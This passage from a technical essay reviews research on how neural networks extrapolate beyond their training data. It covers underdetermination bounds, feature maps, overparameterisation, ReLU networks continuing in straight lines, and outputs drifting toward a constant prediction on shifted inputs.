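So even the best method will pick the wrong function at least 31% of the time in at least one of the two cases. With a hundred times more data, *n* = 40,000, the upper bound on the success rate rises to Φ(5), about 0.9999997, which no longer rules out reliably telling the two functions apart. More data from the same window can therefore distinguish two given functions that differ slightly there.

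But there are always closer pairs. If ε is 0.001, the bound for 40,000 examples is back at 0.69. Some pairs agree exactly on the window. For example, one function can be zero everywhere, and the other can be zero up to the edge of the window and rise steadily after it. For these pairs ε = 0, and the bound is 0.5 for any amount of data.

The proposition is about the worse of two cases, so it doesn't rule out successful extrapolation. A learner that always chooses *P*₁ is right whenever *P*₁ is true and wrong whenever *P*₂ is. If *P*₁ is the kind of function that the world usually contains, this learner will usually extrapolate correctly, but it can't get its preference for *P*₁ from the data in the window. Aguilar and colleagues acknowledge that the need for some inductive bias is an old point. They distinguish their result from the "no free lunch" theorem, which loses its force if one assumes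 that the world is smooth or otherwise regular. Their result needs only two functions, and both can be perfectly smooth, so assuming smoothness doesn't settle which is true, though data from outside the window can.

### The sine and its Taylor polynomial

Their main example pairs sin *x* with its degree-nine Taylor polynomial,

$$T_9(x)=x-\frac{x^3}{6}+\frac{x^5}{120}-\frac{x^7}{5040}+\frac{x^9}{362880}.$$

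Between −π and π, the root-mean-square difference between the sine and the polynomial is 0.0016, about 0.2% of the sine's root-mean-square value. At *x* = 3π, the sine is 0 and the polynomial is about 796. If the labels had noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, a test would need at least about 42,000 examples from between −π and π to identify which function generated them with 95% reliability, whichever function it was.

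Aguilar and colleagues trained a network with five hidden layers of 256 units on sin *x* between −π and π and tested it between π and 3π. One version received *x*. The other received (sin *x*, cos *x*), the output of a feature map, which is a fixed transformation applied to the input before it reaches the network. They also tested two pretrained models without changing their weights. TabPFN predicts one column of a table from the others, and TimesFM forecasts time series. The average errors below are percentages of the average size of the true values, so a model that always predicts zero would have an error of 100%.

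| Model | Input | Error inside the window | Error outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | *x* | 0.3% | 155.9% |
| Network | sin *x*, cos *x* | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| TabPFN | *x* | 0.2% | 226.2% |
| TabPFN | sin *x*, cos *x* | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| TimesFM | past values only | not reported | 8.9% |
| TimesFM | past values, sin *x*, cos *x* | not reported | 1.0% |

The two versions of the network perform about equally well inside the window, but outside it one has about 520 times the error of the other. The network that received *x* did worse there than a constant prediction of zero, much as in Hasson and colleagues' sine experiment.

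This failure does not follow from Proposition 1. The labels in this experiment had no noise, so even the small difference between the sine and the polynomial was detectable, and Aguilar and colleagues say that their bound is vacuous here. The sine fit the data better than this polynomial did, but the network still did not continue the sine. Another function would fit the data as well as the sine only if it matched the sine exactly inside the window.

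The success with sine and cosine inputs is also less impressive than it looks, because one of the inputs is the answer. Linear regression on the same two inputs has an error of 0.0%, with a weight of 1 on sin *x* and 0 on cos *x*. The feature map also wraps the number line around a circle. The input *x* = 7 has the same sine and cosine as *x* = 7 − 2π ≈ 0.72, which lies inside the window, so every test input lands on the part of the circle that the training inputs already cover. The result is therefore consistent with the view that networks only interpolate. As with Marcus's even and odd numbers, whether an input counts as outside the training range depends on the representation. Here the network was given the right representation, and the error inside the window did not show which one that was.

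### Why correct features are not enough

The logarithm is a harder test than the sine because it is not periodic. Aguilar and colleagues compared *y* = *x*² with *y* = 4^(*x* − 1). These are equal at *x* = 1 and *x* = 2 and close in between, but at *x* = 10 they are 100 and 262,144. The training data came from *x*² between 1 and 2, with noise of standard deviation 0.2, and the test inputs ran from 2 to 10. Taking logarithms of both *x* and *y* turns *y* = *x*² into a straight line, log *y* = 2 log *x*.

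Linear regression on the logarithms had an error of 3.2% outside the training range. A neural network on the same logarithms had an error of 83.3%, hardly better than its 85.1% without them, and TabPFN had 85.4%. Log *x* ran from 0 to 0.69 in training and went up to 2.30 in testing. Even with the correct features, then, the test inputs lay outside the training range, and a model still had to continue a straight line, which linear regression does automatically but the network did not do.

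The same thing happened with real data on planets outside the solar system. By Kepler's third law, a planet's orbital period is proportional to *a*^1.5 *M*^(−0.5), where *a* measures the size of the orbit and *M* is the mass of the star. The training set contained 1,881 planets with orbits less than half the size of the Earth's, and the test set contained 481 with larger ones. Using logarithms of both quantities, linear regression was off by 3.8% on the test set and a neural network was off by 60.9%. Without logarithms, the network was off by 79.0%.

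Even a suitable model with the right features needs enough examples. In another experiment, a network was trained on a periodic function of four variables, all of which interacted, and received the exact sine and cosine of each. With 81 examples, its predictions outside the training window were worse than always predicting the average. With 256 examples it explained 66% of the variance there, and with 625 it explained 99%.

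Partly correct features can be worse than raw inputs. On a related four-variable function, the error outside the window was 0.35 with raw inputs but between 0.50 and 0.60 when only one, two or three of the variables had the correct features. With two variables, the exact features gave an error of 0.008 both inside and outside the window. Features whose frequency was 10% too low gave 0.004 inside and 0.258 outside, so they looked at least as good as the exact features when judged only by the error inside the window.

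Aguilar and colleagues conclude that correct features are necessary for extrapolation but not sufficient. They have strong evidence that correct features are not sufficient, but the claim that they are necessary needs some qualification, since TimesFM had an error of only 8.9% on the sine without any sine or cosine inputs. They allow for this by counting a preference built into the model as another way of supplying the same assumption as the features. But then the claim means little more than that a model extrapolates correctly only if something about it favours the correct extrapolation.

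They also tested ways to choose between feature maps in practice. In 300 trials on the sine, they used cross-validation inside the window to choose among four linear regressions, which used sines and cosines, polynomials of degree seven, polynomials of degree nine, or *x* alone. This method selected the sines and cosines 244 times and a polynomial 56 times. When the validation examples came from a narrow strip just beyond the edge of the window, the sines and cosines were selected all 300 times. A small amount of data from outside the window can thus settle which feature map to use when the data inside leave it in doubt, at least between candidates that start to diverge near the edge. In some applications, nobody can collect such data.

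### Two inputs that always agree

Even noiseless data can leave a linear model with two weights underdetermined. Suppose *y* = 2*x*₁, and a second input *x*₂ has no effect on *y* but equals *x*₁ in every training example. A linear model predicts *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂. For a training input (*t*, *t*) this is (*w*₁ + *w*₂)*t*, so the model fits every example exactly whenever *w*₁ + *w*₂ = 2. Infinitely many weights satisfy this, including (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1).

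Gradient descent selects one of them, depending on the starting weights. The loss depends only on the sum of the weights, so each step changes both by the same amount. If they start at (0, 0), they stay equal and end at (1, 1). On the new input (1, 0), the model then predicts 1, but the correct answer is 2. If they start at (1, −1), they end at (2, 0) and the model predicts correctly, but only by luck. Adding more examples with *x*₁ = *x*₂ would not change this, but a single example with *x*₁ ≠ *x*₂ would determine both weights.

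Starting values matter in real networks too. Aguilar and colleagues trained an image network to recognise tumours in stained tissue from three hospitals, using five different random seeds. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the network gives a random tumour image a higher score than a random normal one. On new images from the same hospitals, the average AUC was 0.998 and the standard deviation across seeds was 0.0001. On images from another hospital, which stained its tissue differently, the average fell to 0.754 and the standard deviation rose to 0.059. When they converted all the images to a common stain, the average at that hospital rose to 0.984 and the standard deviation fell to 0.001.

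D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different models with equally good held-out performance. Their definition does not mention the number of parameters. In several fields, including medical imaging and language processing, they found that models that differed only in their random seed scored almost identically on held-out data but behaved differently when the test conditions changed.

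### Whether the number of parameters is to blame

The linear model has two weights, but its data determine only one number. Removing one weight does not reliably solve the problem, because the training data give no basis for choosing which input to remove. If *x*₂ is removed, the remaining model must learn *y* = 2*x*₁, which solves the problem. But removing *x*₁ instead leaves a model that learns *y* = 2*x*₂, which fits the training data just as exactly and predicts 0 at (1, 0), a worse prediction than the larger model's.

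Adding weights can also go either way. Give the model *k* copies of *x*₁ and one of *x*₂, and start all the weights at zero. Gradient descent keeps them equal, so each ends at 2/(*k* + 1), and the prediction at (1, 0) is

$$\frac{2k}{k+1}.$$

With nine copies of *x*₁, the prediction is 1.8, which is close to the truth. With nine copies of *x*₂ and one of *x*₁, it is 0.2. The two models have the same number of weights and the same training error, but they differ in how easily they can use the input that matters.

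Small models can also fit the same data exactly in many ways. Yousefzadeh points out that if a straight line can separate two groups of points with a gap between them, infinitely many lines can. He therefore calls a model overparameterised only if it could lose some of its parameters and still fit the data. By that definition, a line in a plane need not be overparameterised, even though the points don't determine where it runs far from them.

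Some theoretical results suggest that extra parameters help when the inputs change. Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington (2021), in *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression*, study covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs changes but the rule connecting inputs to labels stays the same. Their model is a two-layer network whose first layer has fixed random weights, so training adjusts only the second. They prove that once the model has more parameters than examples, adding more parameters does not increase its error on the shifted inputs. However, if the shift changes the overall scale of the inputs, one component of the error, the bias, can rise with the number of parameters.

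The proof assumes that the training inputs vary at least a little in every direction. A formula they give for ordinary linear regression with *d* inputs and *n* > *d* + 1 examples shows why this matters. The expected error under shift is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n-d-1}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\frac{r_i}{\lambda_i},$$

where λᵢ is the variance of the training inputs along the *i*-th direction and *r*ᵢ the variance of the test inputs along the same direction. If the training inputs have a variance of 0.01 along some direction and the test inputs have a variance of 1, that direction contributes 100 times as much error as it would without the shift. In the example with two equal inputs, the training variance along the direction (1, −1) is exactly zero, and the formula breaks down. Tripuraneni and colleagues therefore exclude the case in which the data leave a direction completely undetermined.

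Hao, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *On the Benefits of Over-parameterization for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, look at benign overfitting, in which a model fits noisy labels exactly and still predicts well on new data from the same distribution. They also use a two-layer network with a random first layer, and they shift each test input by a random amount. As the number of examples grows, the avoidable error on the training distribution goes to zero, while the error on shifted inputs does not. It stays above a constant multiple of

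$$\sigma^2\tau\left(\frac{p}{m}+s\right),$$

where σ² is the variance of the label noise, τ the size of the shift, *p* the number of inputs, *m* the number of hidden units and *s* the share of the input variance that lies in low-variance directions. Widening the network reduces *p*/*m*, and averaging the predictions of several independently trained networks has a similar effect.

The benefit of widening the network is limited because *s* does not depend on the width. In Hao and colleagues' two worked examples, *s* approaches 1 as the data grow. Since *m* is at least *p* in their theorem, widening the network indefinitely lowers the bound by only about half. They also assume that, with the best weights, the network matches the true function for every possible input, including those unlike the training examples. This assumption removes most of the problem that concerns Aguilar and colleagues.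 Hao and colleagues' lower bound describes the damage from fitted noise, which more width can reduce.

The kind of shift also matters in linear models. *Benign Overfitting in Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Linear Models* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proves that benign overfitting can survive a shift if the covariance of the new inputs meets certain structural conditions. *Minimum-Norm Interpolation Under Covariate Shift* (2024) separates a few high-variance directions, which carry the signal, from a long tail of low-variance ones. Adding parameters makes an exact fit more robust to shifts in the tail but does not change its robustness to shifts in the signal directions.

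Experiments on minority groups seem to show the opposite. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020), by Sagawa and colleagues, uses Waterbirds, a set of pictures in which most water birds appear against water and most land birds against land. It measures error on the worst group, typically a rare combination such as a water bird on land. A small model with 90 random features got 26.6% of its worst group wrong. Models large enough to fit every training example got at least 42.4% wrong, even though their average error was lower. Stronger regularisation reduced the large models' worst-group error, so size alone does not explain why it was higher.

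*The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (2021) reports that, under ordinary training, larger models generally did no worse on the worst group than smaller ones. On Waterbirds and on MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, larger pretrained models did better on the worst group. Pretraining may give a model features that represent the bird better, which would have the same effect as extra copies of *x*₁ in the linear example. This is a guess, but it would explain why one study found that increasing model size hurt worst-group performance on Waterbirds and another found that it helped.

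These results do not support a general rule about whether more parameters improve or worsen extrapolation. The theorems that favour large models concern average error when one rule holds throughout and the training inputs cover every relevant direction. In the Waterbirds experiments, a cue nearly always agrees with the label, so a large model can use the cue for most pictures and memorise the exceptions. In the linear example, the cue always agrees with the label, so there are no exceptions to memorise, and the problem can arise with only two weights.

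### Whether language models fit their training data exactly

The direct-fit argument assumes an exact fit, which large language models probably do not achieve on their pretraining data. During pretraining, the model predicts each token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it, so an exact fit would mean giving the right token a probability of nearly 1 every time.

Mitra points out that as a dataset grows, a network of fixed size will eventually lose the capacity to fit it exactly. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) describes Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. At 16 bits each, the weights hold 1.12 trillion bits. If each token carried only one bit of information that the preceding text did not supply, reproducing the whole dataset would take 1.4 trillion bits. Ordinary text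 carries more than that per token, so the model could not store the whole dataset even if it used its weights for nothing else.

A typical pretraining run also passes over most of its data only once or a few times, whereas the networks in the random-label experiment saw the same images many times. Some tokens are unpredictable for a model of any size, such as the first token of a document, because documents begin differently and there is no earlier text to indicate which one follows.

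A model like Chinchilla is not overparameterised relative to its pretraining data, though a language model can still memorise particular passages, especially those that occur many times in the data. A large model may also fit a small dataset exactly during later training. Some companies do not publish the sizes of their models and datasets, so the ratio between them is unknown for some current systems.

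Language models therefore do not meet one premise of the direct-fit argument, but underdetermination still applies to them. Proposition 1 does not depend on a model's size or how closely it fits. In the linear example, the problem would remain with infinitely many training examples and only two weights. If two patterns always occur together in the pretraining text, the text does not show which one a model should follow when they no longer occur together.

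### A preference for simple functions

One reply is that learners favour some of the functions that fit the data over others. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning* (2023) that real data tend to have low Kolmogorov complexity (the length of the shortest program that produces them), and that neural networks tend to favour functions that are simple in this sense. Wilson, in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025), recommends combining a very flexible model with a soft preference for simpler solutions that fit the data. Such a model could represent both the sine and a strange function that matches it only inside the window, but it would learn the sine.

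If the world mostly contains simple functions and a learner prefers the same ones, it will often extrapolate them correctly. Proposition 1 allows this because it limits only what the data can contribute. Underdetermination alone therefore doesn't show that networks can't extrapolate. Whether they do so correctly depends on how well the preference they actually have matches the functions in the world.

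When Aguilar and colleagues trained the network that received *x* on the sine, its error was 155.9% against the sine and 100.6% against the Taylor polynomial. When they trained it on the polynomial instead, the errors were nearly the same, at 154.3% and 100.5%. Both times, it produced a smooth curve that eventually levelled off. A flat curve is simple in one sense, but it was the wrong continuation of both functions.

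TimesFM did much better on the sine, presumably because pretraining had given it a bias toward repeating patterns. The bias remained when the data came from the polynomial, and the model's forecast was then within 9.5% of the sine but off by 99.8% from the polynomial.

Extrapolation also depends on what counts as simple. SINDy searches for a formula with few terms from a list that the user supplies. With sines and cosines on the list, it continued the sine outside the window with an error of 0.0%. With powers of *x*, its error on the sine was 0.0% inside the window but more than 9,999% outside. On data from the Taylor polynomial, powers of *x* gave an error of 0.0% both inside and outside. The same preference for short formulas led to opposite results because the two lists make different formulas short. Kolmogorov complexity similarly depends on the programming language. Changing the language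 changes the complexity by at most a constant, which is negligible for a large dataset but can decide a comparison between two short formulas.

Training may not find the simple answer even when the model can represent it. Aguilar and colleagues gave a network adjustable sine and cosine features, so that training could in principle find the right frequency for a periodic function of one variable. The network's average error outside the training range was 0.736, compared with 0.949 for a network given raw inputs and 0.004 for one given the exact features. Its error had a standard deviation of 0.492 across 100 seeds, so the outcome depended heavily on where training started.

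Simplicity gives no clear answer in the example with two equal inputs. If "simple" means small weights, the simplest exact fit is (1, 1), which has the smallest sum of squared weights but predicts wrongly at (1, 0). If it means using as few inputs as possible, (2, 0) and (0, 2) are tied, and only one of them is right.

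## What a trained network outputs far from its data

Training data don't determine how a function continues beyond them, but a trained network still gives an output for every input. Far from the data, that output depends on the network's architecture and the weights set by training. In networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs), the architecture alone determines the general shape of the continuation.

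### Why a ReLU network ends in straight lines

Take a network with one input and one hidden layer of *m* units:

$$h(x)=c+\sum_{i=1}^{m}a_i\max(0,\,w_i x+b_i).$$

Unit *i* switches on or off at its breakpoint, *x* = −*b*ᵢ/*w*ᵢ. Its output is zero on one side of the breakpoint and a straight line on the other. No unit switches between two neighbouring breakpoints, so *h* is a sum of straight lines there and is therefore straight too. There are at most *m* breakpoints. To the right of the last one, every unit with a positive *w*ᵢ is on and every unit with a negative *w*ᵢ is off, so the slope of *h* is constant and equals the sum of *a*ᵢ*w*ᵢ over the units that are on.

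This also holds for deeper networks. A weighted sum of piecewise linear functions is piecewise linear, and cutting it off at zero adds at most one break to each piece, so the number of pieces stays finite. With several inputs, the same reasoning applies along any straight line through the input space.

Suppose such a network fits *y* = *x*² between −3 and 3 with a break every half unit. Its last piece joins (2.5, 6.25) to (3, 9) and has a slope of 5.5, so beyond the data it predicts 9 + 5.5(*x* − 3). This gives 25.5 at *x* = 6, where the true value is 36, and 157.5 at *x* = 30, where the true value is 900. Finer pieces barely help, because even if the last piece had a slope of 6, the parabola's slope at *x* = 3, the prediction at *x* = 30 would be only 171.

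In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) fitted *x*² on the same interval, −3 to 3, with networks of twelve hidden units trained on 5, 10, 25 and 150 evenly spaced points. The trained networks used 10, 10, 11 and 12 breakpoints respectively, while the error inside the interval fell from 0.399 to 0.052. Most of the improvement came from placing the breakpoints better, since twelve units can supply at most twelve. More points inside the interval improve the fit there, but the network still outputs straight lines outside it.

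The last breakpoint can lie outside the data. In *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization*, Guo, He and Morel (2026) trained a network with six hidden units on the line *y* = 2*x* + 1 for *x* between 0 and 1.98. When all six breakpoints started at 1, the test error fell steadily. When one breakpoint started at 2, its unit was off for every training example and so received no gradient. The unit switched on for test inputs above 2, with weights that training had not adjusted, and the test error stayed higher. A network can therefore make errors outside its data even when the correct continuation is a straight line.

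### Other activation functions

Networks with other activation functions (the function each hidden unit applies) extrapolate differently. A sigmoid unit's output stays between 0 and 1 and levels off in both directions, so a network of sigmoid units levels off too. When Rocha and colleagues fitted one to *x*² between −3 and 3, it flattened near 20 on one side and 23 on the other, well above the value of 9 at the edge of the data.

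GELU, an activation common in language models, multiplies *x* by Φ(*x*), the same normal probability as in Proposition 1. A single GELU unit grows on one side and goes to zero on the other, which might suggest that a GELU network diverges on only one side. But a network usually has units facing both ways. For two opposite units,

$$x\,\Phi(x)+(-x)\,\Phi(-x)=x\,(2\Phi(x)-1),$$

which approaches |*x*| in both directions. In a trained network with 64 units, 34 had positive input weights and 30 had negative ones, and the slopes far from the data were +5.50 on the right and −5.93 on the left. At *x* = 200 the network output about 1,100, and the true value is 40,000. Of 15 such networks, 14 diverged on both sides. The exception, a poor fit, had ended training with only positive input weights.

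### Convergence to a straight line along every ray

A network with a million units might in principle keep bending for a long way beyond its data. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* proves that a very wide one does not. Take a two-layer ReLU network *f*, trained with squared loss, and move away from the origin in a fixed direction *v*, so that the input is *tv*. Then there is a slope β_v such that, for any step *h* > 0,

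$$\left|\frac{f((t+h)v)-f(tv)}{h}-\beta_v\right|\le\frac{C}{t}.$$

The slope β_v and the constant *C* depend on the training data and the direction, so the theorem allows functions such as |*x*| that are linear along each ray but not overall.

The proof relies on the neural tangent kernel. When gradient descent takes a small step to correct the output at a training example *x*ⱼ, the output at any other input *x* also moves, in proportion to

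$$K(x,x_j)=\langle\nabla_\theta f(x),\,\nabla_\theta f(x_j)\rangle,$$

where θ stands for all the weights and the gradient lists how the output responds to each. In most networks *K* changes as training proceeds. In an infinitely wide network with suitably scaled random starting weights and infinitesimal steps, each weight hardly moves and *K* stays fixed. If we leave aside the output before training, the trained network is then

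$$f(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{n}\alpha_j K(x,x_j),$$

with the coefficients αⱼ chosen so that *f* fits every example exactly. Of all the exact fits that this kernel allows, it is the one with the smallest norm, a specific measure of size. So in this setting we know which exact fit training selects.

For a ReLU network, the kernel compares inputs by features that are linear in the input apart from an on/off switch for each hidden unit. As *t* grows, the switches for the input *tv* settle into their final states, leaving only the linear part. With a constant 1 appended for the bias, the input is (*tv*, 1). If *v* has length 1, this vector makes an angle of arctan(1/*t*) with (*v*, 0), the direction it approaches. A randomly oriented unit has yet to reach its final state only if its boundary passes between the two vectors, which has a probability of arctan(1/*t*)/π. That is about 3% at *t* = 10 and 0.3%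 at *t* = 100.

This formula weakens one step of the direct-fit argument. The output is a weighted sum of similarities to the training examples, and for a ReLU network the similarity generally grows in proportion to the distance as *x* moves away from them. The sum therefore keeps its slope outside the data, whereas the local averaging of labels that Hasson and colleagues describe would go flat.

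Real networks have finite width, and their kernels change during training, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to them. The experiments in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* suggest that the theorem's conclusion holds anyway. Across networks of various depths and widths, straight lines fitted to the predictions outside the training range explained over 99% of the variance in those predictions. As expected, the networks failed to extrapolate quadratic, cosine and square-root functions.

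### When a network continues a linear rule correctly

If the true function is linear, a network that continues in straight lines can be right at any distance, provided the lines have the correct slopes. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* gives two conditions that guarantee this for the same very wide networks and a target of the form β·*x*. The first is that the training set contains *d* mutually perpendicular inputs and their negatives, where *d* is the number of input dimensions. These 2*d* examples are enough for the network to match the target everywhere. The second, more practical condition is that the support of the training distribution contains a connected set that meets every ray from the origin, as a square around the origin does. The network then converges to the target as the number of examples grows.

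Ordinary linear regression needs only *d* independent examples to determine a linear function of *d* inputs. The network needs more because it can represent more functions, including ones that bend at the origin. If every training input is positive, hidden units that activate only for negative inputs never receive a gradient, so nothing makes the slope for negative inputs match the slope for positive ones. In experiments, error outside the training range was small when the data covered all directions and much larger when some input features were always positive or never varied.

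The condition may help explain why Aguilar and colleagues' network did not continue a straight line even when it received logarithms. The training inputs covered only one side of the origin, unless someone centred them first. The labels were also noisy, which the theorem doesn't allow for.

### Graph networks and built-in nonlinearity

Graph neural networks process objects joined by links, such as towns joined by roads. Each object, or node, holds a list of numbers. At every step, a small ordinary neural network computes a message from each neighbour, and a fixed operation combines the messages. Some graph neural networks solve problems on graphs much larger than their training graphs, which seems surprising if their components can only extrapolate linearly.

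The shortest-path problem shows how they manage it. The classic Bellman–Ford algorithm finds the distance from a starting node to node *u* by repeating

$$d_k(u)=\min_{v}\big[d_{k-1}(v)+w(v,u)\big],$$

where *v* runs over the neighbours of *u* and *w*(*v*, *u*) is the length of the link. If the network combines messages by taking their minimum, the learned component only has to add two numbers. That is a linear function, and the component can continue it to lengths it never met in training. If the network combines messages by summing them, the learned component has to make up for the missing minimum, and no straight-line continuation will do that.

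*How Neural Networks Extrapolate* proposes the general hypothesis that a network extrapolates well when its architecture or inputs supply the nonlinear steps and leave only linear ones to learn. It proves the hypothesis in one simple case, finding the largest number of links at any node in a graph. A one-layer network that takes a maximum over nodes learns this function exactly, again assuming infinite width, if the training graphs vary enough. Training only on rings, for example, does not provide enough variation, because every node in a ring has two links. Networks that sum over nodes do not extrapolate well on the same problem.

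In experiments on both problems, networks with the right maximum or minimum had much lower error on unfamiliar graphs. For shortest paths, error was also higher when the training graphs had very few or very many links. In a third experiment, on bodies moving under gravity, networks given masses, positions and velocities failed on unfamiliar masses and distances. Performance improved when the inputs included, for each pair of bodies, the mass times the displacement divided by the cube of the distance. This quantity adds no information, since it can be computed from the other inputs, but it already contains the nonlinear part of Newton's law.

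These networks were trained by gradient descent and have far more weights than examples, yet they extrapolate, in one case provably. So it is not true in general that such networks cannot extrapolate. In each case, though, someone who knew how to solve the problem had chosen the minimum, the maximum or the force law.

### Drift towards a constant

On images and text, researchers have found a different pattern. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, define the best constant prediction as the single output that minimises the average training loss when the network has to ignore its input:

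$$f^{*}=\arg\min_{f}\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell(f,y_i).$$

With squared error, this is the average label. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, it gives each class a probability equal to its share of the training labels. With the Gaussian loss, where the network outputs a mean and a standard deviation, it is the average label with a large standard deviation.

They trained networks on eight datasets with these three losses and tested them on shifted inputs: corrupted photographs, sketches, skin images from another country, and reviews by other customers. To measure each shift, they trained a simple classifier to tell the new inputs from the training ones. The better the classifier did, the closer the network's outputs tended to be to the best constant. This held for convolutional networks and for a small transformer, the architecture behind language models.

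The drift seems to have two causes. First, unfamiliar inputs produce smaller features in the later layers than familiar ones do, because the weights respond strongly only to the few directions in which training features vary, and unfamiliar features lie partly outside those directions. Second, the output then depends mostly on the bias terms, which are the same for every input. When Kang and colleagues set the features at a late layer to zero, so that only the biases determined the output, the result was close to the best constant.

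They also prove a version of this for an idealised deep network whose only bias is at the end. As the network gets deeper and wider, each layer responds to nearly a single direction, and an input that misses that direction in any layer adds very little to the final output. The final bias is proportional to the sum of the labels (+1 or −1) of the training examples nearest the decision boundary, so it approximates the best constant only if those examples have the same mix of labels as the whole dataset.

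Under the Gaussian loss the predicted spread gets larger, as the best constant requires, so the drift is not just a shrinking of the outputs. The test on reviews is weaker evidence because it used only reviews that the network misclassified. Networks tend to be less confident on their mistakes, so this choice probably made the drift look stronger.

In some clear exceptions, the output moves away from the best constant. On adversarial digits, which are images altered slightly to make a network fail, the outputs lay further from the constant than on ordinary digits, and the features were larger. Kang and colleagues suggest that the alterations push the features in the directions the weights respond to most. In a network that estimates age from faces, blurring the image moved the output towards the constant, but speckled noise moved it away, towards higher ages. The researchers guess that the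 network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

The drift can be useful if the best constant is a cautious answer. In one experiment, a network predicted the reward for each of eleven actions. It could name one of ten classes, which earned +1 if right and −4 if wrong, or abstain, which earned 0. The best constant for naming any given class is 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5, which is worse than abstaining. As the images became noisier, this network abstained more often. An ordinary classifier almost never did, because abstaining was never the correct label in its training.

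### How both results can hold

"Far" means different things in the two results. The theorem about rays concerns inputs that grow without limit. A sketch or a rotated digit has pixel values in the same range as the training images, but in a different arrangement. The proof by Kang and colleagues assumes inputs of length at most 1.

A single network can output nearly a constant on some unfamiliar inputs and grow linearly away from it on others. Suppose that for an unfamiliar image *x* the features have shrunk so much that they contribute only 0.01 to the output, and that the final bias is 0.5. The output is 0.51, close to the constant 0.5. If the network has no other biases, multiplying every pixel by *t* multiplies the features' contribution by *t*, so the output becomes 0.01*t* + 0.5. It grows linearly with *t* and reaches 10.5 at *t* = 1,000.

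A network's response to inputs far from its data also depends on the number of input dimensions. In one dimension, an input can leave the data only by moving further left or right, and a trained network's output usually changes when it does. In *d* dimensions, a random unit vector has a component of only about 1/√*d* along any given direction. For an image of 150,528 numbers, that is about 0.003, so random noise mostly misses the directions to which the weights respond, which are the directions an adversary searches for.

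Rocha and colleagues reconcile the results differently, by restricting their claim of divergence to regression networks without normalisation and attributing the drift to bounded outputs, normalisation layers and high-dimensional inputs. Bounded outputs and normalisation can't be the whole explanation. The networks that predicted rewards had unbounded outputs, and Kang and colleagues found that features behaved in much the same way with no normalisation, batch normalisation and layer normalisation in networks tested on digits and small photographs.

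The effect of normalisation as inputs grow depends on its type. Layer normalisation subtracts the average of a layer's values and divides by their standard deviation. Doubling all the values leaves the result unchanged, so if every path through the network passes through such a layer, the output along a ray generally settles at a constant. That constant may differ from ray to ray and need not be the best one. After training, batch normalisation subtracts and divides by fixed numbers saved from training, which is a linear operation. The output of a ReLU network that uses it therefore still becomes a straight line far enough along each ray, and can diverge.

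Attention, the operation by which a transformer combines information from different positions, replaces each position's values with a weighted average across positions. An average cannot exceed the largest value in it, but those values can grow with the inputs, so attention alone does not bound the output. Transformer outputs usually stay bounded because the network normalises its activations before the final layer. Bounded outputs can still be wrong, and if a transformer represents a quantity with a single bounded output, some numbers will be too large for it to output.

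### Unseen digits and the path kernel

The kernel in the theorem about rays is fixed, but a similar formula holds when it changes. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos proved in 2020 that for any differentiable model trained by gradient descent with very small steps, the output at *x* changes over training by a sum of contributions from the training examples. With squared error, as Guo and colleagues write it,

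$$f_T(x)-f_0(x)=-\frac{2}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\int_0^T\big(f_t(x_n)-y_n\big)\,K_t(x,x_n)\,dt,$$

where *K*ₜ is the kernel at time *t*. Each example contributes its remaining error times its similarity to *x*. They extend the result to the random batches and optimisers that people use in practice, and they conclude from their experiments that networks mainly memorise and interpolate.

The main experiment used a network trained on the handwritten digits 0 to 4. The gradients that the kernel compares were reduced to two dimensions and plotted for all ten digits. The five training digits formed separate clusters. The digits 5 to 9 did not, even though some of them resemble training digits, as a 7 resembles a 1.

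The picture is suggestive, but the experiment gives no accuracy for the unseen digits. The network had no label for a 7, so it couldn't have classified one correctly. Reducing many thousands of dimensions to two can also hide differences. A better test would be to train a simple classifier on the same gradients and measure how well it separates the digits 5 to 9.

Their other results are mixed. A network trained on all ten handwritten digits did relatively well on printed versions of 0 to 5 and 8, but poorly on 6, 7 and 9. For five letters, similarity to every digit was low.

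The formula also covers models that extrapolate perfectly, such as a straight line through the origin, so it doesn't in itself favour interpolation. For *h*(*x*) = *wx*, the gradient with respect to *w* is *x*, so *K*(*x*, *x*ₙ) = *x* *x*ₙ. Every contribution is then a multiple of *x*, and so is their sum.

### Built-in remedies and what they assume

Choosing an activation function that resembles the target can improve extrapolation. In experiments in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, networks with tanh units, which level off in both directions, extrapolated tanh functions well if the training range was wide enough, but not other functions. Two-layer networks with squaring units extrapolated quadratics well, but four-layer ones did not, because squaring three times in a row produces powers up to the eighth, and nothing in the training range forces the higher powers to vanish.

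Using periodic activations assumes that the function repeats in the quantity to which the network applies them. Sine and cosine feature maps rely on the same assumption, but periodic activations build it into the network. They are also hard to train, and the experiments with cosine units used at most two input dimensions. Rocha and colleagues tried sine units on sin(*x*² + *y*²), which repeats in the squared distance from the origin rather than in *x* or *y*. Their networks fitted the training data between 6 and more than 100 times better than a ReLU network. At greater distances their error was between 1.10 and 1.31, compared with 2.33 for ReLU. Always outputting zero would have done better than either, because the target stays between −1 and 1.

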